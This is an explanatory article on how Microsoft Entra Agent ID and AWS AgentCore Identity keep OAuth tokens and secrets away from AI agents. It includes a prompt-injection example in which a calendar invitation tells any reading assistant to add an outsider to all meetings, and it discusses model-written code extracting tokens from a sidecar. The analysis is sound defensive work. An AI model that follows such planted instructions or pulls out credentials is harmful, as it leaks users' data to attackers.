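# Enterprise identity services for AI agents: how far they keep credentials away from the agent

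## What keeping credentials outside an agent means

An AI agent is a language model together with the code that runs it, calls tools and passes the results back to the model. An agent needs credentials to work in a company's systems. A credential is anything that proves identity or grants access, such as a password, an API key (a fixed string that a service accepts from a program), a private key or a token. Since 2025 Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Okta have sold services that give an agent its own identity and manage the credentials it uses. To varying degrees, these services provide credential externalisation, which means keeping credentials, and the power to set their scope and revoke them, in a system the agent does not control.

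Suppose Maria asks an agent to book an hour with a colleague next week. The agent looks for a free slot and adds an event to her calendar. The calendar service should reject any such request without proof that Maria allowed it, so the booking needs a secret, and some person or program has to hold it.

The crudest secret an agent can hold is Maria's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with giving passwords to third-party applications. The application has to store the password, typically in clear text, and gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit. Maria can't cut off one application without changing her password, which cuts off all of them, and a break-in at any one exposes her account. OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the password with a token that allows certain actions for a certain time. The token gives less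 access than the password, but the agent still needs it to book the meeting.

### The model and the code around it

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a program running in a loop. Engineers from AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises OAuth. It is a work in progress and is not binding, but its description of an agent is useful.

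Maria's request goes to the agent's code, the ordinary program around the model. The code sends the model its context, which is all the text the model reads: instructions, conversation, tool descriptions and earlier tool results. The model returns text that names a tool and gives the details, such as the calendar tool, Tuesday at ten and one guest. The code then calls the tool, adds the result to the context and sends it back to the model, repeating these steps until the task is done.

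Only the agent's code sends requests to the calendar. To book a meeting, the model needs to supply just a time, a title and a guest list. The code can then attach the token to the request, much as a browser attaches a cookie that the user never reads. The agent can therefore do the same tasks with the token hidden from the model. Hiding the token from the code takes more work, because another program then has to attach it.

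### Four places a secret can sit

Credentials are farthest from the model when they are held by the issuer, the server that creates tokens, or by a token vault, a service that stores tokens and keys and releases them to authorised agents. An attacker who breaks into either one may get the credentials of every user and agent it serves, so moving credentials out of the agent both moves and concentrates the risk. An attacker who has only taken over Maria's agent gets much less, but the agent can still ask the vault for tokens in the normal way, and the vault has no obvious reason to refuse. The vault's release policy then limits what the attacker can get. In AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology*, for instance, the vault gives a credential only to the combination of agent and user that originally obtained it.

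The next arrangement is a gateway, a separate service that receives the agent's tool call, adds the credential and forwards the request. A smaller separate process on the same machine can do the same job, but with weaker isolation. For example, the agent asks for a calendar event on Tuesday at ten, and the gateway supplies the token. Whoever controls the agent can make any call the gateway allows while that control lasts, but cannot copy the token and use it later from another computer. The agent must still prove its identity to the gateway, and the credential it uses to do so usually stays in the agent's runtime.

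The runtime is the container or virtual machine in which the agent's code runs. A token there may be in memory, in a file or in an environment variable (a named setting that the operating system passes to a program). Anyone who can run code there can probably copy the token. In an ordinary web application, an outsider would need a serious break-in to do that. But many agents run code that the model has just written, so the model can reach a secret in the runtime even if nobody put it in the model's context.

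The worst place for a credential is the model's context, because a model can repeat any text it has read in a reply to the user, in a web address it asks a tool to open or in an email it drafts. An attacker can exploit this by putting persuasive text in front of the model, without access to the machine. The credential also spreads without an attack, because the code sends the context to the model again on each turn of the loop, often to another company's servers, and may save the conversation in logs. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log token identifiers or hashes instead of full tokens, but a saved conversation that contains a token still records it in full.

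An agent can also misbehave without an attacker, for example by misreading its task and deleting a week of meetings. In that case, the token's permissions matter far more than where it is stored.

### The parts of OAuth

OAuth has four roles. Maria is the resource owner. The calendar service is the resource server, which holds the data and accepts tokens. The authorization server signs Maria in, records her approval and issues the tokens. In a company, this is often the identity provider, the system that signs in users and software and confirms their identity to other services. The client is the software that requests access, and Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in that role.

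The client receives an access token, a usually short-lived credential that the resource server accepts as permission for a request. It may also receive a refresh token, which lasts longer and which the client uses only to get new access tokens without asking Maria again. Hardt specifies that the client sends the refresh token to the authorization server and never to a resource server, so a compromised calendar service could collect access tokens but not refresh tokens.

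Two properties limit what a token can do. Its scope lists the actions or data it permits, and its audience is the service for which it is valid. The client may request any scope, but the authorization server may grant less, in which case it must tell the client what it granted. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines the rights in a request as the Cartesian product of scope and audience, meaning every requested scope at every target service. If an agent asks for "read" and "write" at the calendar, the mail server and the file store, it is asking for 2 × 3 = 6 permissions, although booking Maria's meeting takes only two.

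Most tokens in use are bearer tokens. The IETF's *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A thief who copies a bearer token from an agent's runtime can use it just as the agent can until it expires or the issuer revokes it.

A bound token works only with a private key that belongs to the party it was meant for. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell et al., 2023) describes one way to bind a token. The client generates a key pair and proves to the authorization server that it holds the private key, and the server ties the token to the public key. For every later request, the client signs a new proof that covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The resource server checks the signature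 against the public key tied to the token. A stolen token is useless by itself as long as nobody can extract the private key.

Binding a token to a key does not stop an attacker who can already run code inside the client. Fett and colleagues consider a malicious script injected into a browser application. The script cannot take the key but can use it to sign things, and they think there is most likely no feasible defence at this layer. The script can also sign proofs with future timestamps and steal them along with the token, unless the server requires a fresh random value in each proof. They were writing about browsers, but the same seems true of an agent running hostile code in its own runtime.

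Audience restriction addresses a different kind of theft, in which a dishonest or compromised service replays the tokens it receives at other services. Fett and colleagues concede that it would prevent this but say many deployments have found it too cumbersome. The IETF's 2025 security guidance for OAuth lists both measures as defenses against the misuse of stolen tokens.

### Three ways to get a token

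For Maria's calendar the natural route is the authorization code grant, in which a user consents:

1. The agent's code sends Maria's browser to the authorization server, along with the agent's identifier and the scope it wants.
2. Maria signs in there and approves or refuses.
3. The server sends her browser back to the agent with a single-use code, which should last ten minutes at most.
4. The agent's code presents the code directly to the server, proves its own identity and receives an access token and perhaps a refresh token.

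Maria's password never reaches the agent, and the access token never passes through her browser. The client does receive both tokens, however, so they end up in the runtime if the client is the agent's code. With OAuth alone, the agent therefore gets a token instead of the password. A vault can receive and store the tokens in the agent's place. AWS's *Supported authentication patterns* describes such an arrangement for an agent that schedules meetings in Google Calendar.

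With the client credentials grant, the software acts as itself and no user takes part. The client proves its identity and the authorization server returns an access token, normally without a refresh token because the client can request another access token. AWS's example is an agent that gathers data from several internal systems on a schedule and writes it to a data warehouse. The permissions belong to the agent and stay the same whoever is asking, which is fine for a nightly job but risky for an agent that takes requests from many people.

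Hardt allows this grant only to clients that can keep a secret. It is doubtful that an agent can do so if it runs model-written code next to its own client secret, which is in effect the software's password. Kasselman and colleagues reject static client secrets and want agents to identify themselves with short-lived credentials tied to a cryptographic key. They also call static API keys an antipattern, because these keys work for anyone who holds them, carry no identity, tend to be long-lived and are hard to replace.

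Token exchange, which Jones and colleagues standardised as RFC 8693, means trading one token for another with a different audience, scope or holder. Suppose Maria has already signed in to the agent, and the agent reaches the calendar through a separate tool server. The tool server receives a token meant for itself. Kasselman and colleagues warn against passing that token on to the calendar, because doing so raises the risk of theft and lets an attacker move from system to system. With token exchange, the tool server presents the token to the authorization server and gets back a new one that is valid only at the calendar, perhaps for only a minute, and Maria doesn't see a second consent screen.

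Two details of the standard matter for agents. It allows an authorization server to exchange tokens for callers who haven't proved who they are, and Jones and colleagues point out that a thief could then trade one stolen token for others. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the old one does not revoke the new one unless the particular system adds that behaviour.

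### Delegation and impersonation

An exchanged token can present the agent's action in two ways. Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed pieces of text whose fields, called claims, a service can read and check directly. Here is a made-up one for Maria's booking, decoded, in the format of Jones and colleagues:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example.com",
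  "exp": 1791370800,
  "scope": "events.read events.write",
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "scheduling-agent"
  }
}
```

The "iss" claim names the issuer, "aud" names the audience, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The "sub" (subject) claim names Maria, and the "act" (actor) claim names the agent acting for her. Because the token names both, it represents delegation.

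Without the three lines of the "act" claim, the token becomes an impersonation token, which names only the user. The calendar then treats the agent's request as Maria's own. If the agent moves a meeting at three in the morning, the log will attribute the change to Maria, and an administrator cannot block the agent at the calendar without also blocking her.

The kind of token the authorization server issues depends partly on the request. A client must present a token for the user and may add one for the actor. Jones and colleagues note that delegation is impossible without the actor's token. If the client includes it, the server still decides which kind to issue based on its own policy. When several agents hand a task along, the server can record the chain by nesting one "act" claim inside another, but the receiving service must base its decision only on the user and the current actor, because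 the earlier actors are listed just for information.

An "act" claim does not reduce what a token permits. A delegated token for Maria's whole calendar permits as much as an impersonation token with the same scope, unless the calendar has a rule that treats agents differently. The claim makes such a rule possible and lets the log show accurately who acted. The format is also not fully agreed. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's name in a different claim, "client_id", and McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that the existing standards supply the parts but no consistent way to use them.

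### Why a hidden secret can still do harm

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

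A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority that it could not keep apart: the user who ran it and its licence to write to its own directory. He proposed using capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing file.

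Agents reproduce the confused deputy problem in at least two forms, one of which is close to Hardy's original. If a company uses the client credentials grant to give an agent standing access to all its personnel records, any employee can ask about a colleague's pay, and only the model's judgement prevents the agent from revealing it. Token exchange largely fixes this. In an example from AWS, an employee asks an agent for her benefits summary, the personnel application receives a token that carries her identity, and the application returns only the records she could have opened herself. The same risk arises wherever a server between the agent and the data has its own authority. The security guidance for the Model Context Protocol (2025), or MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, lists the confused deputy as an attack on proxy servers.

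The other form can occur even when the token is correct. Suppose an outsider sends Maria an invitation and writes in the description that any assistant reading it should add a certain address to all her meetings. The agent reads the calendar to find a free hour, so the description enters the model's context alongside Maria's request, and the model may treat both as instructions. If it does, it produces a well-formed call, the gateway attaches a valid token with the right user, audience and scope, and the calendar adds the address. The outsider then receives the details of her meetings. Keeping the token in the gateway does not prevent this, though a narrower scope would reduce the damage and a prompt asking Maria to confirm might stop it.

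### Four questions for any service

Externalisation comes in degrees, and a service can do well on one count and badly on another. Four questions bring the differences out:

- Where does each credential sit?
- Who sets its scope?
- Who can revoke it?
- Can the model read it?

Applied to Maria's calendar, they separate four arrangements that a sales page might describe in much the same words.

| Arrangement | Where the credential sits | Who sets its scope | Who can revoke it | Can the model read it? |
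|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria types her password into the chat | Model's context and agent's code | Nobody; it opens the whole account | Maria, by changing it everywhere | Yes |
| Agent's code holds OAuth tokens | Access and refresh tokens in the runtime | Authorization server, within Maria's consent | Authorization server, at Maria's or an administrator's request | If a tool or model-written code can reach them |
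| Vault releases access tokens to the agent | Refresh token in the vault, access token in the runtime | As above, with the vault's release policy on top | As above; the vault's administrator can also stop further releases | The access token, by the same routes; the refresh token, no |
| Gateway adds the token | Both tokens outside the runtime; the agent's own credential for the gateway inside it | As above, with the gateway's rules on which calls may pass | As above; the gateway's administrator can also block calls | No, unless a response happens to contain it |

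The question about location needs a separate answer for each credential. AWS lists secure storage "without exposing secrets to agent code" among the core capabilities of its identity service. In its benefits example, the developer's tool calls that service and gets back a scoped access token. The two statements are consistent if "secrets" means client secrets and stored refresh tokens, but an access token is also a credential, and until it expires it can be used to read the employee's records. Vendors' documentation describes only what a service is designed to do, and there are few independent tests of whether running deployments behave that way.

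## Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft Entra ID is the identity provider behind Microsoft 365 and the Azure cloud. Each customer has a tenant, which is a private directory of accounts for its people and software. Entra issues tokens to those accounts. Developers used to register an AI agent as an ordinary application, so administrators could not easily set rules that applied only to agents. Entra Agent ID gives agents their own type of account.

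An agent's account in Microsoft Entra Agent ID has no password, key or other secret. The credentials belong to a template that many agents can share. A company therefore has fewer secrets to store and replace, but a thief who gets the template's credential can act as any agent made from it.

### Blueprints, agent identities and user accounts

An agent identity blueprint is Microsoft's template for agent identities. In Microsoft's example, a company deploys a sales assistant separately for North America, South America, start-ups and other groups of customers. The blueprint records what these assistants have in common, such as their name, publisher and basic permissions. Each deployment gets its own agent identity, the account it uses to reach other systems. Logs can then show which assistant did something, and an administrator can still set one rule for all of them.

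An agent identity belongs to exactly one blueprint and works in only one tenant. A blueprint can serve many tenants, such as when a software company offers an agent to its customers. When a customer adds the blueprint, Entra creates a blueprint principal, a record that represents the blueprint in that customer's tenant. Audit logs list this principal as the creator of new agents, and Microsoft tells customers to delete the principal to remove the blueprint.

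Some systems accept only user accounts. An agent that needs its own mailbox or a presence in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, can therefore have a second account, called an agent's user account. Each one belongs permanently to a single agent identity. Microsoft describes an AI sales representative that has a mailbox, appears in the company address list and reports to a human manager. Maria's scheduling agent doesn't need such an account if it only edits her calendar. Microsoft advises companies to create these accounts only when necessary, because they bring licences, group memberships and user policies.

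The blueprint can hold three types of credential:

- A client secret is a string that works like a password.
- A certificate goes with a private key that the software uses to sign its requests.
- A federated credential is an instruction to Entra to accept a token from another source that it trusts. This source is often a managed identity, an account that Azure creates for a machine or service and whose keys Azure stores and replaces itself.

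Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) reports an independent test confirming that these credentials sit only on the blueprint. Entra rejected the tester's attempts to add credentials directly to a blueprint principal and to an agent identity.

### How an agent gets a token for itself

Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes the two requests needed to get an access token for an agent that works without a user, such as one that compiles a nightly report. Both use the client credentials grant, in which software acts as itself.

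1. The software asks Entra for an exchange token in the blueprint's name. It proves its identity with the blueprint's credential and names one agent in a field called "fmi_path". Entra returns a token that Microsoft labels T1.
2. The software asks for an access token in the agent identity's name and gives T1 as proof of identity. Entra checks that T1 came from that agent's blueprint, then returns an access token for the service the agent wants to use.

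T1 only proves to Entra which agent is asking. A file store or calendar would reject it.

Microsoft describes the blueprint as sending the first request and the agent identity as sending the second. Both are directory records, so a program must send the requests for them. If the developer adds nothing else, that program is the agent's code, which then holds T1, the final access token, and any client secret or private key. The agent's runtime may therefore contain all of these credentials, even though the agent identity has none in the directory.

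The access tokens in Compass Security's tests were bearer tokens that lasted about ten or twenty minutes.

An agent's user account needs one more token. According to Microsoft's *Agent's user account impersonation protocol*, the software obtains T1 as before and exchanges it for a second token, T2, which it uses to act as the user account. The account has no password for an attacker to guess, but it still depends on the blueprint's credential.

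### How an agent gets a token for Maria

To book Maria's meeting, the agent needs a token that names both the agent and Maria. It gets this token through a form of token exchange that Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* calls the on-behalf-of flow.

1. Maria signs in through a client application, such as a web page or phone app. This application has its own registration in Entra, because neither a blueprint nor an agent identity can open a sign-in page.
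2. Entra gives the client application a user token, called Tc, whose audience is the blueprint. The application passes Tc to the agent's code.
3. The software obtains T1 with the blueprint's credential, exactly as it would for an agent acting alone.
4. The software asks for a calendar token in the agent identity's name. It presents T1 to prove which agent is asking and Tc to show that Maria has signed in.
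5. Entra checks both tokens and returns an access token for the calendar, in which Maria is the subject and the agent is the actor.

The result is delegation, since the token names both the user and the agent. Entra also enforces the audience of Tc, the token that the client application sends. If that token is meant for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, Entra refuses the exchange. An agent therefore can't exchange just any token that a user's application holds.

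Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about T1's audience. The page on autonomous agents lists the blueprint, while the page on the on-behalf-of flow lists Entra's token-exchange service and says that other fields tie T1 to the blueprint and the agent. The second account fits the request better, because the software names the exchange service as the target when it requests T1.

Entra can also issue a refresh token so the agent can keep working after Maria has left. The software must present a T1 each time it uses the refresh token, so a thief who copied only the refresh token could not use it.

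Maria has little say over what the agent may do. Entra returns an error if an agent identity tries to show her a consent screen. An administrator has to approve the permissions in advance, usually on the blueprint, and the agent inherits them. This spares staff a consent screen they might accept without reading, but the administrator then decides whether the scheduling agent may write to people's calendars.

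### Whether the sidecar hides the credentials

Microsoft offers a separate program to handle these exchanges. Microsoft launched it as the Microsoft Entra SDK for Agent ID and calls it the Microsoft Entra ID Auth SDK (sidecar) in newer documentation. A sidecar is a container that runs next to the one with the agent's code. According to Microsoft's *Authentication with Auth SDK sidecar*, the sidecar holds the blueprint's credential, obtains T1 and the access token, and stores tokens for later use.

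The agent's code can use the sidecar in two ways. It can call the address "/AuthorizationHeader" to get a header, which it must attach to its own request. The header contains the access token, so the token enters the agent's code. Or the code can call "/DownstreamApi", and the sidecar makes the request itself, much like a small gateway. The agent's code should then receive only the calendar's answer.

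The sidecar is therefore designed to keep the blueprint's credential away from the agent's code in both cases, but it keeps the access token away only when it makes the call itself. In Microsoft's worked example for an agent built on Amazon's model service, the agent requests an authorization header and so receives an access token, even though *Integrate AWS Bedrock agent* states that the agent never manages credentials. The token is a credential, though a much less valuable one than the blueprint's secret.

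Maria's user token also remains in the agent's code, because the code has to pass it to the sidecar. A thief could not use the token directly with the calendar, because the calendar is not the token's audience. To exchange it, the thief would need T1 or access to the sidecar.

Access to the sidecar is the main weakness. It has no port on the host machine, and Microsoft intends only containers on the same private network to reach it. Microsoft warns developers never to expose it to outside traffic, since strangers could then obtain tokens. But the agent's own container has to reach it. If the model writes a program and the agent runs it there, that program can probably request a header and print the token, and the token then enters the model's context as a tool result. Microsoft lists an address for header requests that carry no user token. The caller also names the agent identity it wants,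 so hostile code in one agent might be able to request the token of another agent under the same blueprint.

A developer could reduce this risk by running model-written code in a separate container that can't reach the sidecar. Compass Security requested tokens with its own tool instead of the sidecar, so its tests don't show how well this separation works.

### Client secrets and managed identities

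A client secret has to be stored, typically in a configuration file or an environment variable. It is in the sidecar's container if the agent uses the sidecar, and otherwise in the agent's runtime. Anyone who copies the secret can use it from another computer until it expires or an administrator deletes it. The secret that Compass Security's tester created was valid for a year.

With a managed identity, the developer has no long-lived secret to store, so an attacker can't find one in a code repository or an old backup. Azure keeps the underlying key and gives a short-lived token to software running on the right machine or service. The software presents that token to Entra as the blueprint's credential. An attacker who can run code in a place where Azure issues these tokens can still request one. Depending on how the operator has set up the containers, the agent's own container may be such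 a place, and the sidecar would then protect less than it appears to.

Microsoft warns against client secrets in production and prefers managed identities. That advice is sound, but a managed identity mainly changes how a thief gets in and how long the stolen credential lasts. It doesn't reduce the number of agents at risk, because whoever holds the blueprint's credential can put any of its agents in the "fmi_path" field. The token requests imply the following:

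| What the thief copies | What it allows | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| The blueprint's client secret | Tokens for every agent under the blueprint, and the creation of new agents | Until it expires or an administrator deletes it |
| A managed identity token that the blueprint accepts | The same | Until the token expires |
| T1 | Tokens for one agent | Until T1 expires |
| An access token | Requests to one service as one agent, or as that agent acting for one user | Until the token expires |

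One leaked blueprint secret could expose up to 250 agents, the limit per blueprint reported in *Understanding and Preventing Entra ID Agent Identity Attacks*, a guide from Semperis, which sells identity security software. If the blueprint serves several tenants, the secret works for its agents in all of them.

Microsoft advises companies to use separate blueprints for test and production systems, and for agents that run on different platforms or are run by different teams. It accepts a single blueprint for three retail agents that the same team built and runs in the same place, because an attacker who broke into one would probably reach the others anyway. This rule seems reasonable, but it depends on the company considering it before creating its agents.

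### Who sets the scope

An agent identity can inherit permissions from its blueprint or receive them directly. Microsoft recommends putting the permissions that every agent needs on the blueprint and giving any others to individual agents.

An agent inherits a permission only if the blueprint marks it as inheritable and an administrator grants it to the blueprint principal in the tenant. The blueprint can list permissions one by one or allow everything for a particular service, such as Microsoft Graph. With the second option, every agent also inherits any permission that an administrator later grants to the principal for that service. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities admin* recommends starting with a short list. It also states that a blueprint can pass on permissions for at most ten services, with at most 40 listed permissions for each.

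Compass Security found that inherited permissions don't appear when someone looks up the agent identity itself, for example through Microsoft Graph. To learn what an agent can do, an administrator has to compare the blueprint's settings with the grants on its principal. An agent that appears to have no permissions may therefore be able to read the whole directory.

When an agent acts for itself, its code has little control over the token's scope. The code's request ends in ".default", which requests all the permissions an administrator has already granted at that service. The code can't request more, and it can't use this request to limit the token to one small task. In the on-behalf-of flow, the code can name a particular permission, so Maria's agent could request access only to her calendar.

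Conditional Access adds a check before Entra issues a token. An administrator can, for example, refuse tokens to an agent that calls from an unfamiliar network or that Microsoft's monitoring has marked as high risk. Agents can't answer a prompt on a phone, so the usual rule that everyone must confirm a sign-in doesn't work for them. According to msft-ai-security.pages.dev's *The Identity Problem* (2026), an independent guide, these checks apply when the agent requests its final token, but not when the software obtains T1 or when a blueprint gets a token to create new agents. A thief with a stolen client secret may therefore be able to obtain T1 even if a rule blocks the final token.

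Microsoft also bars some permissions. No agent identity can hold the Global Administrator role, which controls the whole tenant, or the Graph permission to read all chats as an application. When Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services, Entra blocked 97 of them, about 9 percent, and allowed the rest.

Most of the 944 allowed Graph permissions are presumably harmless, but Compass Security classed six as dangerous. One of them, Application.ReadUpdate.All, lets an agent add credentials to other applications in the tenant, even though Microsoft blocks the similar Application.ReadWrite.All. Another lets an agent assign administrator roles, and the tester used it to turn an ordinary account into a Global Administrator. Entra also let agents hold the Exchange Administrator role and the Owner role on Azure resources. An administrator must choose to grant each of these,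 but a company can't assume that Microsoft's block list will prevent a bad decision.

### The permission to create more agents

Semperis reported that every blueprint receives a permission called AgentIdentity.CreateAsManager, which lets it create, update and remove agent identities. Its researchers tried to revoke the permission and could not. Agent ID was in preview when they wrote this, so Microsoft could have changed the permission before the general release. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) gives the release date as May 1, 2026.

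It had not changed by the end of that month. Compass Security found the permission in every token it obtained for a blueprint principal, even when neither the administration website nor Microsoft Graph listed it as granted. Compass Security doesn't report trying to remove the permission, but an administrator would have difficulty revoking a grant that neither tool shows. It cautions that Microsoft is changing the product quickly, so this may no longer be true.

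Microsoft lets a blueprint create agents because that is what a blueprint is for. This permission gives no direct access to mail or files, and a new agent can do very little if its blueprint has no inheritable permissions. But if the blueprint passes on the right to read every group in the directory, someone who steals the blueprint's credential can create a new agent that has this right from the start. Rules and alerts that an administrator has set up for particular agents would not cover the new one, although a rule for the whole blueprint would.

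A blueprint from another company is riskier because that company keeps the credential. Once a customer's administrator has approved the blueprint and its permissions, anyone with the credential can create agents in the customer's tenant and use the permissions those agents inherit. Compass Security showed that an attacker could abuse this by persuading an administrator to approve a malicious blueprint. Entra requires separate approvals for the blueprint and its permissions, but an administrator who has been fooled may well give both.

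People inside the company can also take over a blueprint by adding a credential to it. Compass Security ran roughly 460 tests of who could change what, and the change went through in only 60. Blueprint owners and holders of the Agent ID Administrator and AI Administrator roles could make every change Compass tried on a blueprint. Sponsors, the people accountable for an agent's purpose, could not add credentials. Neither could the two general application administrator roles, which is an improvement over ordinary applications. A company should protect a blueprint's owner as carefully as the most powerful agent under that blueprint.

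### Which agents have an agent identity

Agent ID covers only agents that someone has registered or a Microsoft product has added. Microsoft's *Agent ID governance overview* includes agents built in Foundry, Microsoft's developer platform, and programs hosted on Azure App Service and Azure Functions. Developers can connect agents on other companies' platforms through the sidecar or through federation, in which Entra accepts a token from the other platform.

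Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building agents with little or no programming, has automatically given all new agents an agent identity since March 18, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Migrate Copilot Studio agents to Agent ID*. Agents created before that date may still use ordinary application accounts, as may agents from organisations that had opted out or had not yet opted in. Republishing such an agent doesn't give it an agent identity, and as of June 2026 Microsoft had no tool to convert it.

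The company instead has to build a new agent, set up its connections again and retire the old one. Microsoft recommends this for moderately used agents and suggests watching the replacement for 10 to 14 days before retiring the original. It tells companies to leave heavily used agents as they are until an automatic conversion exists, so the agents a business depends on most may be the last to come under agent-specific rules.

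New Copilot Studio agents are better protected in one respect. *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains that Microsoft owns their blueprint and controls its credentials, so nobody in the customer's tenant, not even an administrator, can generate tokens for them. Several kinds of administrator can create a secret for an older agent's application account, but Copilot Studio gives that account no permissions, so the secret would not give access to any company data.

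A Copilot Studio agent can also have an agent identity without using it to reach data. These agents work through connectors, ready-made links to services such as a calendar or a customer database. When the builder publishes an agent, Copilot Studio lists its connectors as permissions on the agent identity. But Entra enforces these permissions only when the agent runs in Teams. In other channels, the agent still uses the older connector sign-in, and Conditional Access rules for the agent identity don't apply to its connector calls.

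The list also leaves out custom connectors, MCP servers and tools that call a web service directly, so an administrator who checks only the Entra page could miss an agent's riskiest tool.

Agents from Agent Builder, a simpler tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, have no agent identity at all.

### Agents that run on their maker's credentials

Some Copilot Studio agents access company systems with the account of the person who built them, called the maker. Microsoft's *Configure no maker authentication* explains that the maker adds a tool, such as a connector to a file store, and signs in with their own account. When a colleague later uses the agent, the tool still runs with the maker's access.

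If a payroll manager connects an agent to the personnel files in this way, any employee who can use the agent might get it to reveal a colleague's salary. This is the confused deputy problem again, and here the agent's authority comes from the manager's own account.

With end-user credentials, each employee signs in and the tool can open only what that employee can already open. Both options are available by default, so the maker chooses between them unless an administrator intervenes. *The Identity Problem* describes a scan before publication that warns makers who have chosen their own credentials, but they can dismiss the warning and continue.

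An administrator can block maker credentials for a whole environment, Microsoft's term for a separate workspace for apps and agents. The block takes effect almost immediately and also covers existing agents. However, agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working, because no user is there to sign in. To keep those agents running safely, a company would need to give them their own narrow permissions.

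The same problem occurs in Security Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for security teams. According to *The Identity Problem*, custom agents there can run under the account of whoever configured them. That person is often a senior administrator, so anyone allowed to use the agent could benefit from very broad access.

### Release status in late 2026

Microsoft has released the core of Agent ID, but some surrounding parts arrived later or are still missing. The table gives the latest dated evidence for each, mostly from May to August 2026.

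| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Blueprints, agent identities and their token flows | Generally available since May 1, 2026 |
| Wizard for creating an agent identity on the administration website | Preview in June 2026 |
| Sidecar | Available; Microsoft calls it ready for production |
| Conditional Access for agents | Preview in April 2026; licence plans due to roll out from July 2026 |
| Agent identities for new Copilot Studio agents | Automatic since March 18, 2026 |
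| Automatic conversion of older Copilot Studio agents | Planned, but not available in June 2026 |
| Administrator control that blocks maker credentials | General availability due on August 25, 2026; off by default |

Two of these dates are uncertain. Microsoft's June documentation still described a temporary option for companies to opt out of agent identities in Copilot Studio. *Copilot Studio agent governance*, a post by the software company Simform, reports that the option ended in July 2026. The August date for the maker-credential control comes from a Microsoft notice that itelio, an IT services company, reposted. An earlier notice had scheduled much the same control for October 30, 2025.

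Some of the protection also costs extra. Every Entra customer can create blueprints and agent identities, but Conditional Access for agents requires a suitable Entra or Microsoft 365 plan and a licence for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. The Microsoft 365 E7 plan includes both. A company without these licences can still keep the blueprint's credential in the sidecar, but it can't use agent-specific rules to refuse a token to someone who has stolen that credential.

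## AWS AgentCore Identity

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a group of AWS services for building and running agents. One of them, AgentCore Identity, gives each agent an identity, obtains credentials for it and stores them in a vault. Companies can use it for agents that run on AWS or elsewhere.

The vault gives the agent's code the credential it needs for the next request, but does not release refresh tokens or OAuth client secrets. The code receives an access token for an OAuth service, which often lasts an hour or two, but if the service takes API keys, the code receives the key itself, which may work for years.

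### Workload identities, credential providers and the vault

A workload identity is the directory record that represents one agent. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* explains that AgentCore Runtime, AgentCore's hosting service, creates this record when a developer deploys an agent there. A developer who hosts the agent elsewhere creates it by hand. According to AWS's *Features of AgentCore Identity*, the record contains details such as the agent's name, its ARN (the identifier AWS gives every resource) and the web addresses that users may return to after giving consent. The list includes no password or key. An agent's right to use its record comes from AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM), the system that decides which AWS calls a program may make.

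A credential provider holds the settings for one outside service. For Google, these include the client ID and client secret that the company received when it registered its application there. For a service with simpler security, it holds just an API key. AWS has filled in most of the technical settings for Google, GitHub, Slack, Salesforce and Atlassian. Several agents can use the same provider.

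The token vault stores users' OAuth tokens, client secrets and API keys in encrypted form. AWS keeps the client secrets and API keys in Secrets Manager, its general store for passwords and keys. AgentCore used to create and manage those secrets itself, so a company couldn't choose its own encryption key when AgentCore created one. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now allows you to bring your own secrets* (2026) announced on June 1 that a provider can point to a secret the company already manages, with its own encryption key, access rules and automatic replacement schedule. AgentCore still uses the secret the same way at runtime, so the agent's code receives the same thing as before.

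### Maria's booking, step by step

AWS's *Securing AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* describes a case much like Maria's, in which a user of a web application asks an agent to schedule a meeting in Google Calendar. The case involves three access tokens: the user's, the agent's and Google's. The company has already created a workload identity for the agent and a credential provider for Google.

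1. Maria signs in to the web application. Amazon Cognito, AWS's sign-in service, gives the application an ID token, an access token and a refresh token. The company could use another identity provider here.
2. Maria asks for the meeting. The application sends her request and her access token to the agent's code.
3. The agent's code calls AgentCore Identity with the two inputs that AWS's *get_workload_access_token_for_jwt* requires, the agent's name and Maria's token. AgentCore Identity checks the token's signature and expiry date, then returns the agent's own token, which it has tied to Maria.
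4. The agent's code presents its own token and asks for a Google token. The vault has none for this agent and Maria, so AgentCore Identity returns a link to Google's sign-in page. The code passes the link to the application, which opens it in Maria's browser.
5. Maria signs in to Google and consents.
6. The application confirms that the person who consented is the person who asked. AgentCore Identity then gets an access token from Google, and a refresh token if Google issues one, and stores both under the agent's ID and Maria's ID.
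7. The agent's code asks for the Google token again. This time it receives the access token from the vault.
8. The code attaches that token to a request and sends the booking to Google Calendar.

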